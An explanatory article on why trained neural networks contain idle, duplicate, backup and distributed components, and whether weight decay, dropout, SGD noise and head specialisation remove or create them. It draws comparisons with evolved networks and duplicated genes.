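# Redundancy in Trained Neural Networks: How It Arises and Whether Training Removes It

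## What redundancy and selection pressure mean in a trained network

A trained neural network is redundant to the extent that it would compute much the same thing with some of its parts removed. Large networks tend to have many such parts. Engineers delete neurons, and sometimes entire layers, from language models to reduce the computation needed to run them, and the smaller models often keep much of the original's ability.

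Redundancy in a trained network is puzzling because training adjusts the network to do one thing, such as predicting the next word of a text, and nothing in that aim obviously requires redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Later layers changed their output in response, and when the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, this made up for about 70% of the damage to the model's preferred next word. Nobody disables layers while a model is in ordinary use, so protection against it looks like "a waste of parameters", in the researchers' words. This raises the questions of why training leaves such structure in place and whether anything in training removes it.

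### How a network works and how it learns

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

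Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An optimiser such as Adam rescales these steps, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

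Two common additions to training, weight decay and dropout, matter for redundancy. Weight decay steadily pulls every weight towards zero, whether or not it is useful. "Coupled" weight decay adds this pull to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, while "decoupled" weight decay, as in AdamW, applies the pull separately. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network has to produce good outputs without them.

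Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each word or word fragment (token) in the text. Each layer contains an attention block, whose several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the stream. If z is the stream after layer l, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then

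z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

A final step turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because each block only adds a term to a sum, a transformer can lose a whole layer and later layers will still receive the rest of the sum.

### Four kinds of redundancy

An *idle unit* is a neuron, head or layer that contributes so little that removing it does almost no harm. A *duplicate unit* repeats the activity of another unit, or a linear combination of the activities of several. A *backup component* contributes more to the output when another component stops working. In *distributed computation*, many units share one computation and no single unit matters much.

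*Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses a small construction to show that idle units and duplicates can occur without each other. A network's last hidden layer has activities u and output weights w, so the output is w·u. One way to double the layer's width without changing the output is to add unrelated neurons with output weights of zero. These neurons are idle but duplicate nothing. Another way is to copy u exactly and give the two halves output weights w/2 + η and w/2 − η, where η is large. The η terms cancel, so the output is still w·u. Every neuron now has a duplicate, but deleting one neuron prevents the cancellation and changes the output greatly. A smaller network could still produce the same output, but only if the deleted neuron's output weight were added to that of its duplicate.

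Idle units are also distinct from distributed computation, and a layer can have either without the other. For example, a layer of ten neurons might supply a signal of strength 1 to a network that answers correctly as long as the signal stays above 0.75. If the computation is concentrated in three neurons that supply a third each, the other seven are idle, but losing any of the three reduces the signal to 0.67 and the network fails. If the computation is distributed so that each of the ten supplies a tenth, none is idle, and losing any one leaves a signal of 0.9, which is enough.

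| | Concentrated on three neurons | Spread over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Idle neurons | 7 | 0 |
| Most neurons one can delete by choosing carefully | 7 | 2 |
| Chance of surviving the loss of one random neuron | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of surviving the loss of two | 47% | 100% |
| Chance of surviving the loss of three | 29% | 0% |
| Participation ratio | 0.3 | 1 |

The concentrated layer has more room for deliberate deletion, but the distributed layer copes better with small accidents, so neither is simply more redundant. The participation ratio in the last row measures how evenly n units share a quantity. It equals (Σa)² / (n Σa²), where a is each unit's share, and ranges from 1/n, when one unit has everything, to 1, when all shares are equal. The ratio does not show whether units are duplicates. If the ten neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, one neuron with a larger output weight could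 replace them all, but they are not duplicates if each responds to different inputs and supplies a tenth only on average.

Both arrangements occur in practice. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31 and examined a layer of 256 neurons. Ordinary training with Adam and coupled weight decay gave a participation ratio of 0.60, equivalent to 154 neurons sharing the work equally, and left about 84 neurons nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the ratio rose to 0.99, equivalent to 254 neurons, and no neuron was nearly unused. The networks still added by the same method, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. As in the ten-neuron example, the distributed networks tolerated random deletions better but left less to prune, so the rescaling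 had removed one kind of redundancy and increased another.

Backup components are harder to spot because they can look idle in an intact network. Earlier researchers had identified eight backups among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads by how much damage removing each one causes picks out these eight only slightly better than chance, while ranking them by how much their effect grows once three primary heads are removed picks them out almost perfectly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such components already push against the main one in the intact model, rather than waiting in reserve, and that disabling the main one only releases this opposition.

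### Redundant on which inputs, and within what tolerance

Because nobody can check a network on every possible input, a claim of redundancy always involves a set of test inputs, a measure of difference and a tolerance. A group of components is redundant if removing it changes the output by less than the tolerance, on average over the test inputs. Casper and colleagues measured the share of test images whose label stayed the same after a deletion. *Skip-It?* (2025), a paper on skipping layers, gives several definitions with an explicit tolerance. Under its geometric definition, a layer is redundant if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input, and under its functional definition, a layer is redundant if skipping it hardly changes performance on a given task.

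Such measures can give different results for the same model. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, looked for the most expendable layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. A standard measure of similarity between layers' activities identified layer 7, but removing it raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 9.6%. A test that swapped two layers and compared the model's outputs identified layer 17, and removing that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

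The choice of test matters at least as much. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave it the same exam questions under different scoring rules. When they scored the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven layers from the same model. Its average perplexity rose from 10 to 21 when they chose the layers by their effect on ordinary text, and to 166 when they chose them by their effect on commonsense questions. Biologists attach a similar condition to redundant genes. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic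 Robustness*, report that up to half of the mutations that knock out a yeast gene hardly affect fitness under the growth conditions applied.

Researchers must also choose a tolerance when they look for the parts that a network does need. A circuit is the set of components that carries out one identified behaviour. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject, and scored candidate neurons on necessity and sufficiency. Neurons are *necessary* to the degree that the model's preference for the correct verb disappears when their activity is fixed at its average. They are *sufficient* to the degree that the preference flips when they are given the activity they would have had with a subject of the other number ("keys" for "key"). They measured the circuit's size as the fewest top-ranked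 neurons that reach 50% on both scores. A stricter threshold could only enlarge the circuit and shrink the remainder that appears redundant.

Redundancy also can't be judged one part at a time. A network may be able to lose either of two backups but not both, and two neurons whose effects cancel may be removable only together. The word has a separate statistical sense too. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines redundancy as how far a set of variables is from statistical independence. By that definition, a neuron that always outputs zero adds no redundancy, even though it is the clearest example of an idle unit.

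### Selection pressure, and how far training resembles evolution

Selection pressure in training is anything that systematically favours some internal structures over others. The main source is the loss. Other sources are weight decay, random noise in the updates, dropout and, in later stages of training, rewards for good answers. These pressures don't always act on the same weights. If a ReLU neuron never becomes active on the training data, the loss has no effect on its weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them.

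The term comes from evolutionary biology, and part of the comparison is sound. Training, like natural selection, has no foresight: each step depends on performance now, and small changes accumulate into complicated structure that nobody designed. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes in one form,

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

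Here θ stands for a network's parameters or a population's average traits. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to θ, M rescales the movement, b collects other influences such as momentum and regularisation (including weight decay), and ξ is noise. As Frank stresses, the shared form is a way of dividing up change. It does not by itself predict that the two processes build similar things, and M differs between them. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits across the population, so a population can respond to selection only where its members vary, whereas plain gradient descent needs no such variation.

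Random mutation with selection can train a network in much the same way as gradient descent, although the mutations themselves are undirected. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network trained by small random changes to all its weights. Their training rule always accepts a change that lowers the loss and sometimes accepts one that raises it, with a lower probability for larger increases. In the limit of small changes, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, and averaging over many runs removes the noise. But schemes in which populations of networks exchange information, or in which mutations rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

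The more serious difference between training and biological evolution is that training has no population. A training run keeps one network and overwrites it at every step, so no variants compete, die or leave offspring. Ordinary training also has no counterpart to gene duplication, which is a major source of redundant genes. The spare neurons are there from the start because someone chose a wide layer.

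In biology, direct selection for robustness to mutation is usually weak. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) reports that the advantage of robustness is only about as large as the mutation rate μ, and that selection can act on it only when the population size times μ is much greater than one. The paper concludes that robustness is rarely an adaptation in its own right. This argument does not transfer to neural networks. A single network does not compete with more robust ones, but gradient descent can still favour robustness when the network is trained with dropout. Dropout randomly disables units at every training step, so the loss directly reflects how the network performs when damaged.

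Unused structure also decays differently in genomes and networks. *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* points out that when a gene has an exact copy, mutations can ruin either one without reducing fitness, so it is hard to see how full redundancy could last. Mutation erodes whatever selection does not maintain. The nearest equivalent in a network is weight decay, and a training run without it may have nothing that steadily erodes unused structure.

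### Three candidate explanations

Biologists have argued about the origin of robustness since the 1920s, when R. A. Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane disagreed over why some gene variants dominate others. De Visser and colleagues divide the modern theories along the same lines, according to whether robustness evolved for its own sake, comes with the trait itself, or is a side effect of robustness to the environment. Payne and Wagner add chance and other non-adaptive forces as possible causes. The question is still open for genomes. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* calls the idea that buffering evolved to control genetic variation highly contested. For trained networks, there are three possibilities.

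Redundancy may be a neutral leftover, present because the network began with more capacity than the task needed and no selection pressure removed the surplus. If so, redundancy should grow with spare width, and even a mild penalty on unused weights should reduce it.

Redundancy may also be a by-product of something useful. The fruit-fly gene *snail* has two enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch it on, and under normal conditions either is enough. Payne and Wagner report that at extreme temperatures losing either one disturbs the gene's activity, so the apparent spare probably helps the fly cope with heat and cold. A network's spare parts could likewise help it handle rare inputs, or result from an arrangement that keeps weights small or makes learning easier. This kind of redundancy should increase or decrease with the useful property, and broader testing should show that some of the apparently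 spare parts are needed.

Finally, training may favour redundancy itself, because fragile networks perform worse when components fail. Dropout would create this pressure explicitly, but it cannot be the only cause, since the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without any form of it. They conjecture that there is a "natural dropout", in which gradient descent occasionally breaks a component by accident and networks that can compensate do better during training. If they are right, redundancy should increase with the amount of damage during training and persist even when it has disadvantages.

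Different kinds of redundancy in one network may have different origins. In the addition networks of Sager and colleagues, nearly all 256 neurons had output weights of similar size when the network first fitted its training data. Idle neurons, which are easily mistaken for leftovers, appeared as training continued.

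## What theory predicts: when copies are free, costly or favoured

Copying a neuron leaves the loss unchanged. Weight decay either adds no penalty for copies or penalises them, depending on how many layers of weights each copy needs, and dropout favours them. These results come from simple arithmetic that compares only finished networks. Whether training produces copies also depends on noise in the updates and on the order in which units learn.

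### Copies and the loss

Take a neuron with incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a, so that it contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the output when the input is x. Now replace it with k neurons that all have incoming weights w, and whose outgoing weights a₁, …, aₖ add up to a. Together they contribute

a₁·ReLU(w·x) + … + aₖ·ReLU(w·x) = a·ReLU(w·x),

exactly as the single neuron did. This holds for every possible input, so no amount of extra training data would make the loss lower for one version than for the other.

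When two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so the data cannot determine each one separately. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, call this an overlap singularity. Similarly, when a unit's incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. In both cases the loss is flat in some directions, and learning nearby tends to be slow. Orhan and Pitkow trained 100 networks with 30 hidden layers to classify small images. The ten that learned worst had smaller incoming weights than the ten that learned best, and their units were more alike. Poor learning might have caused this similarity, but an intervention supports the researchers' view that similarity impairs learning. Training improved when they pulled each unit's bias (a constant added to its input sum) towards its own random target, which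 makes exact copies unlikely.

Skip connections, which carry a unit's activity directly past a layer, also break the symmetry, because two units with identical weights still receive different direct inputs. A transformer's residual stream is a skip connection, but it runs around each MLP block, not into the block's hidden neurons, so those neurons can still be exact copies of one another without increasing the loss.

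### Copies under weight decay

With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A single ReLU neuron contributes a² + ‖w‖² to this sum, where a is its outgoing weight and ‖w‖ is the length of its vector of incoming weights, w. Doubling w and halving a doesn't change the neuron's effect on the output, which depends on the sizes of these weights only through their product, the neuron's strength A = |a|·‖w‖. For a given strength, the contribution is smallest, at 2A, when the two sizes are balanced, with |a| = ‖w‖ = √A. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay approaches this balance, with the difference a² − ‖w‖² shrinking exponentially.

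If k balanced copies split a total strength A equally, each has strength A/k and a weight decay penalty of 2A/k, so the total penalty is still 2A. Exact copies in a two-layer network therefore change neither the weight decay penalty nor the loss.

Weight decay favours making similar neurons identical, but it does not favour merging them once they are identical. Suppose two neurons of strength 1 are active on the same inputs, have outgoing weights of the same sign, and have incoming weights that point 60° apart. Their combined penalty is 4. A single neuron of strength √3 could produce the same combined output with a penalty of 3.46, and two exact copies with half that strength each could do so with the same total penalty.

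Copies become costly when each needs more layers of weights to itself. Consider a path through L weights that multiply together to give A. The cheapest arrangement makes every weight A^(1/L), at a total cost of L·A^(2/L). If k separate paths each supply A/k, the cost is

k · L · (A/k)^(2/L) = L · A^(2/L) · k^(1−2/L),

so splitting multiplies the cost by k^(1−2/L).

| Weights in each path (L) | Cost with two paths | Cost with four paths |
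|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

*Cost relative to a single path.*

At L = 3, the penalty for two paths is 26% larger than for one. In the L = 1 row, the copies already exist and the penalty applies only to the weights that read from them. Splitting one weight equally between two identical inputs halves this penalty, so weight decay spreads the weight evenly across all the duplicates.

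This toy calculation assumes that the paths share no weights, that each path is a chain of single numbers with balanced weights, and that the nonlinearity behaves like ReLU, in that doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. Real copies usually share the layers above and below them. If a neuron is duplicated within one layer of a deep network, the copies differ only in their incoming and outgoing weights, so the L = 2 case applies and the copy is free. Normalisation layers, which rescale activity, weaken the link between the size of the weights and that of the output. Decoupled weight decay also does not exactly minimise the sum of squared weights.

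The calculation is different for attention heads. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on from them. If k identical heads share a task, each can pass on 1/k of the information, but each needs full-size query and key weights to attend to the right token. Weight decay therefore adds a penalty for duplicate heads even where it adds none for duplicate neurons.

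### Copies under dropout

Suppose that k copies contribute A/k each, and that dropout keeps each of them with probability p, independently of the others. Standard dropout divides the surviving activity by p, so the average output is still A. Each copy's contribution has variance (A/k)²(1−p)/p, and adding up k of them gives

variance of the output = A²(1−p)/(pk).

With dropout at p = 0.5, a single neuron outputs either 0 or 2A, with variance A². Four copies reduce the variance to A²/4, and the output is zero only when all four are dropped, which has probability 1/16. Expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus this variance, so copies lower the loss directly. In a two-layer network, they do not increase the weight-decay penalty. For separate paths of three weights, with one unit in each path subject to dropout, adding a second path halves the variance but raises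 the weight-decay penalty by 26%.

This calculation holds whenever k units each contribute A/k on the given input and fail independently, even if the units are not duplicates. Dropout therefore favours distributed computation as well as duplication. Exact alignment is one possible result, since Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout made neurons align.

The gain also depends heavily on how often units fail, which matters for the "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues proposed. If accidents disabled each component independently on one step in a thousand, the variance with a single copy would be only about 0.001A², and a second copy would halve it. Accidents would have to be fairly frequent, or last for many steps, to create much pressure towards redundancy.

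### Stochastic collapse

Training usually estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes the updates noisy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can make neurons more alike or shrink their weights to zero, although one might expect it to push identical neurons apart.

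Their argument starts from invariant sets, regions of weight space that SGD can never leave once it enters them, whatever batches it draws. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same gradient, so they remain identical. If a neuron's weights and bias are all zero, and its nonlinearity maps zero to zero, its gradient is zero and it stays off. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets in which one neuron is off and 4,950 in which two neurons are identical.

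Random starting weights almost never lie exactly in such a set, so the question is whether training moves towards one. Let θ be the distance from the set. The noise disappears on the set itself, and close to it the noise is roughly proportional to θ, so each step multiplies θ by a random factor. Random multiplication tends to shrink things: a quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of where it began. More precisely, if the loss makes θ grow at a rate μ and the noise has relative size ζ, then the logarithm of θ drifts at a rate of

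μ − ζ²/2.

When ζ² is greater than 2μ, θ shrinks towards zero even though the loss favours moving away.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has its two lowest points at θ = ±√μ and a local peak between them at θ = 0. With little noise, training settles around the low points, but once the noise is strong enough that ζ² exceeds 2μ, it collapses onto the peak. They derive a similar condition for a network with a single neuron and random errors added to its training targets. The neuron is drawn to zero if the noise, scaled by the learning rate (the size of each step), outweighs the correlation between inputs and targets. Such noise therefore removes neurons that pick up weak signals and leaves those that pick up strong ones.

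After training, two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, had large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where layer width doubles from 256 to 512, which means that many of the added neurons were copies or had vanished. Training longer at a high learning rate, even after test accuracy had stopped improving, left even fewer independent neurons and led to higher accuracy once the rate was lowered.

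The experiments only partly match the theory. In the theory, the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, but changing the batch size had complicated effects in the experiments. Neurons with residual connections form an invariant set only under stricter conditions. For networks with many weights, the researchers proved a condition that is sufficient for collapse but may not be necessary.

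Stochastic collapse suggests that a preference for simpler functions can make a network more redundant. Training cannot reduce the number of neurons in a layer, so if it moves towards a function that needs fewer of them, the rest end up idle or as duplicates.

### Neuron condensation

Duplicates can also form without batch noise. Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network of 200 neurons on four data points, using all four at every step, with weight decay and large starting weights. The input was a single number, so each neuron had one incoming weight and one bias. The ratio between these gives the neuron a direction, which determines the input value at which it switches on. The neurons gathered into a few shared directions in three stages, a process the researchers call condensation.

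During *fitting*, the network learned the four points within a few hundred steps, while the neurons' directions remained widely scattered. A small error persisted because weight decay kept pulling the output away from its targets.

During *compression*, which lasted until about step 16,000, weight decay shrank the neurons' strengths. With smaller weights, the network corrected its errors more weakly, so the remaining error grew. This error determines how the neurons turn. A neuron's correlation with the error depends on its direction, and plotting it for every direction gives a curve with a limited number of peaks and valleys. Neurons with positive outgoing weights turn towards the valleys, and those with negative ones turn towards the peaks. As the error grew, the valleys deepened and the pull on the neurons became stronger.

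*Alignment* followed once the strengths had nearly stopped changing. The valleys then moved slowly enough for neurons to settle into them, and the angles between neurons in the same valley shrank exponentially. By step 80,000 the active neurons had formed tight groups, and the network's output closely approximated the sum of two ReLU terms that had generated the data.

This outcome agrees with the calculation of the weight-decay penalty, which falls when near-copies become exact copies but does not fall further when those copies are merged. The run also produced idle units, because weight decay kept shrinking neurons that were inactive on all the training data. With these settings, such a neuron retains about 4% of its original strength after 16,000 steps.

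The researchers also trained the network from the same large starting weights without weight decay. It fitted the data quickly, but its neurons never condensed. With small starting weights, the neurons condensed even without weight decay, though fitting took longer, so weight decay is only one way to produce duplicates. On more complicated targets, the neurons formed more groups than the target needed, so condensation does not always produce the smallest sufficient set of directions.

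The proof of alignment covers only two-layer networks and assumes that neurons are exactly balanced and do not cross the boundaries at which a data point switches them on or off. In a small transformer, strong weight decay aligned the rows of the query and key matrices in the first layer, but no comparable theory explains why.

### Attention heads that start alike

Swapping two heads in an attention block, like swapping two neurons in a layer, does not change what the network computes. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe how heads come to differ, and in both, the heads first learn the same thing.

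In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion trained one-block transformers on artificial sequences. In the main example, each token depended on the previous twelve, which formed three groups of four with unequal influence. The model had three heads, enough for one per group. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group.

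The researchers prove parts of this account for a simplified version of the task. Heads that start nearly identical move together towards the dominant pattern, and each supplies an equal share of it. Small differences between them grow at most exponentially, so the more alike the heads start, the longer they stay together. In an experiment where the attention weights started exactly equal, the heads never separated and the model learned only one pattern. The proofs assume that attention depends only on position and that the patterns are independent and differ in strength.

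When a head leaves for a new role, the remaining heads compensate. The departing head changes what it passes on faster than where it attends, so for a while it applies its new role to the old positions and adds an unwanted term to the output. Yüksel and colleagues show that the remaining heads develop an opposing term that cancels it, and that this opposing term fades once the departing head's attention has moved. This resembles the opposition between components that Ahmad and colleagues proposed to explain backups, although here it is temporary. It shows that heads can adjust to one another during ordinary training, even when nothing has been broken.

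The simplified theory has as many heads as patterns, so it doesn't cover surplus heads. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, vary the number of heads in a different task. One token in each sequence contains a signal and the rest are noise. The model has to retrieve the signal token, and its output is the plain average of what the heads return. All heads first align with the average signal, then later separate along the other directions in which the signal varies, starting with the direction of greatest variation.

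In this model surplus heads do lasting harm. Softmax, the standard attention formula, makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that matches nothing in a sequence still adds a mixture of tokens to the average as noise. If the signal can also appear with its sign reversed, a head that attends to the right tokens for one version attends to the wrong ones for the other. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the error then stays above a fixed level however the heads are arranged. Learned output weights for the heads do not solve this, because each weight is the same for every sequence while a head's usefulness varies between sequences.

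Changing the attention formula helps. One variant adds a constant to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head output almost nothing. Another normalises attention across all heads together, so that confident heads outweigh the rest. With this second variant and a finite number of possible signals, the error fell to the theoretical minimum once there were enough heads and stayed there when more were added.

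Redundant heads can persist even when they make the output worse, because the architecture has no way to switch them off. But this result depends on the task. Sagitova and colleagues point out that in models of in-context regression, where a transformer infers a numerical relationship from examples in its input, surplus heads become harmless in the limit. Their own model also has only one layer and no residual stream, and it omits the output weights that a real transformer might use to filter out some of the noise.

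### Error correction and singular learning theory

Dropout favours spare parts because units actually fail during training. Singular learning theory suggests that learning might favour fault-tolerant solutions even if nothing ever fails. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, in models where many settings compute the same function. After n examples, the probability of the region around a given solution is roughly proportional to

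e^(−nL) · n^(−λ),

where L is the average loss there and λ is the *learning coefficient*. Between two solutions with the same loss, the one with the smaller λ becomes more probable as n grows.

The coefficient λ is small when the loss rises slowly around a solution, because many nearby settings are almost as good. If changing a weight by an amount w raises the loss in proportion to w², that weight adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises in proportion to w⁴, the weight adds only 1/4. The loss should be flatter in this way around a solution that tolerates small faults, so λ should be smaller.

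Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, make this precise for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. They let the machine that runs a program misread each entry of its code with some small probability w. If one misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output grows in proportion to w, and the loss as w². If the program can absorb any C misreadings, it takes C + 1 to spoil the output, and the loss grows only as w^(2(C+1)). They prove that in this case

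λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)),

where d is the number of different misreadings allowed. Tolerating one error instead of none halves the upper limit.

The worked example is a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Over two steps and six short inputs, 24 of the 30 possible misreadings are harmless when they occur on their own. If only those 24 are allowed, the upper limit on λ is 6, compared with 12 for a program that tolerates no errors. Most of the 24 are harmless because they affect an instruction the program is not using at that moment, rather than because anything repairs the damage. In network terms, much of this tolerance comes from idle parts rather than backups.

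The proof is far from showing that training favours backups. It applies only when certain errors are ruled out in advance. A misreading in the final step comes too late to correct, and the mechanism that takes a majority vote among copies can itself fail, so Murfet and Troiani make no claim about programs in which every error is possible. Error correction also needs extra code, which increases d. Storing each entry three times to survive one error would raise the limit from d/2 to 3d/4, so the inequality does not show that voting lowers the coefficient.

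For neural networks, Murfet and Troiani present the link between internal structure and the shape of the loss as a hypothesis. Gradient descent also does not sample weights according to their Bayesian probability, so even if the hypothesis is correct, researchers do not yet know how closely the solutions found by training match those that Bayesian probability favours.

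## Evolved networks and genomes, where selection is literal

In simulated evolution, variants compete, and researchers can change what selection rewards while keeping the task the same. These experiments show that selection for performance alone leaves spare structure in place when it carries no penalty, and that even a weak explicit penalty can remove some of it. Systems that evolve under frequent damage become more robust, though not always by gaining spare parts.

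### Networks evolved with and without a connection cost

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network had to report whether the left and right halves both contained an object, so the task divides into two independent parts. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Fitter networks tended to leave more offspring, and mutation added, deleted and changed connections. In one set of 50 runs, fitness was the share of correct answers. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. This second criterion applied only 25% of the time, so performance remained the stronger pressure.

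The networks that evolved under a connection cost had fewer nodes and connections than those selected for performance alone. They were also more modular, with nodes grouped into densely connected clusters that had few links between them. Their median score on Q, a standard measure of modularity, was 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the networks selected for performance alone. The connection cost did not hurt performance. The median network evolved with it answered every pattern correctly, while the median network evolved without it answered 98% correctly.

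Clune and colleagues then gave networks that already performed perfectly a new task, reporting whether an object appeared on either side. Networks with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to master it, and networks without one needed 65. With the tasks in reverse order, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The connection cost still applied after the switch, so the difference reflects continuing selection pressure as well as inherited structure. But the extra connections in networks without the cost gave them no advantage in adapting.

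A search for the best network at each level of cost and modularity helps explain these results. It found perfect networks at both high and low cost, so selection for performance gave the low-cost ones no advantage.

In another control, the researchers made mutations that delete connections ten times as likely as mutations that add them, but did not penalise networks for having connections. The number of connections did not fall. If the surplus connections had been idle, these mutations should gradually have removed them. Many were probably necessary to the networks that had them, even though a differently organised network could have done the same task with fewer.

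### Useless bricks in evolved cranes

Pablo Funes, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, evolved Lego crane designs, selecting for arm length. The resulting designs contained bricks with no apparent purpose. Fitness did not depend on the number of bricks, and Funes argues that this helped the search because any variant might lead to a better crane.

In a new run, he added a reward for lightness, inversely proportional to the number of bricks and about a thousand times smaller than the reward for length. Two cranes with equally long arms then scored 24.0029 and 24.0040, which implies that the second had about a quarter fewer bricks. A difference of 0.005% hardly affects a crane's chance of reproducing, so the reward put little selection pressure on the population and mainly broke ties in the choice of a final design. The lighter crane kept one tall column, which balances the load at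 the tip of the arm, although it looks like another surplus part.

### When selection keeps a duplicate gene

Genomes differ from these cranes in that mutation steadily destroys whatever selection does not protect. Suppose that individuals with two copies of a gene leave 1 + s times as many offspring as individuals with one, and that mutation destroys a given copy with probability u per generation. In a large population without recombination, the two-copy type persists only if

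(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1,

which means that s must be slightly larger than u. If the second copy brings no advantage, it eventually disappears.

*Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) reviews several models in which duplicates can last. The copies may differ in how often they mutate or how well they work, or a gene may have another function that selection protects. In another model, developmental buffering, intact genes sometimes fail during development. If each copy fails independently with probability e, an individual develops properly with probability 1 − e if it has one copy and 1 − e² if it has two. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 1 + e, so the second copy's selective advantage, s, equals e. Selection therefore keeps the second copy if developmental failures are more common than mutations that destroy it.

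A duplicate gene can also reduce random variation in how much protein a cell makes. Rodrigo and Fares (2018), in *Intrinsic adaptive value and early fate of gene duplication*, estimate that this raises fitness by about 0.1% on average, enough for selection to act on in moderate or large populations. However, the review *Copy-number changes in evolution* reports that duplications in *Salmonella* reduced fitness by 3–16%, so the harm from a duplication can easily exceed this benefit.

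Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, compared *E. coli* bacteria carrying one working copy of a fluorescent protein gene with bacteria carrying two. The single-copy version also included a disabled second copy, so both versions had the same length of DNA. In each of five rounds, they mutated the gene and kept the brightest cells.

In the first round, mutation destroyed the fluorescence of 74% of the single-copy variants but only 59% of the two-copy variants, so duplication provided robustness. But the spare copies soon decayed. In the two-copy population, 38% of cells had an inactive copy after one round and 81% after four. The researchers introduced about two amino-acid changes per gene in every round, so decay in nature would be slower.

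*Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that duplicate genes in this worm can nevertheless remain redundant for more than 80 million years. Of the duplicate pairs tested, 11% showed effects that appeared only when both genes were suppressed.

The environment may help explain which duplicates survive. Bacteria that live inside host cells have lost much of their genetic redundancy, and *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* attributes this to their predictable surroundings. *Pirellula* bacteria also live in a predictable environment and have few duplicate genes despite their large genomes. This fits the idea that redundancy is a by-product of coping with varied conditions.

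### Survival of the flattest

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. In one experiment, each of 40 ancestors founded two populations, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the population with the lower rate evolved a program that replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. These fast programs won direct competitions at low mutation rates, but the slower ones won at high rates. In Caltech's account of the work, the fast replicators occupy a high, narrow fitness peak, where mutations sharply reduce fitness. The slow replicators occupy a lower but flatter peak, hence the name "survival of the flattest".

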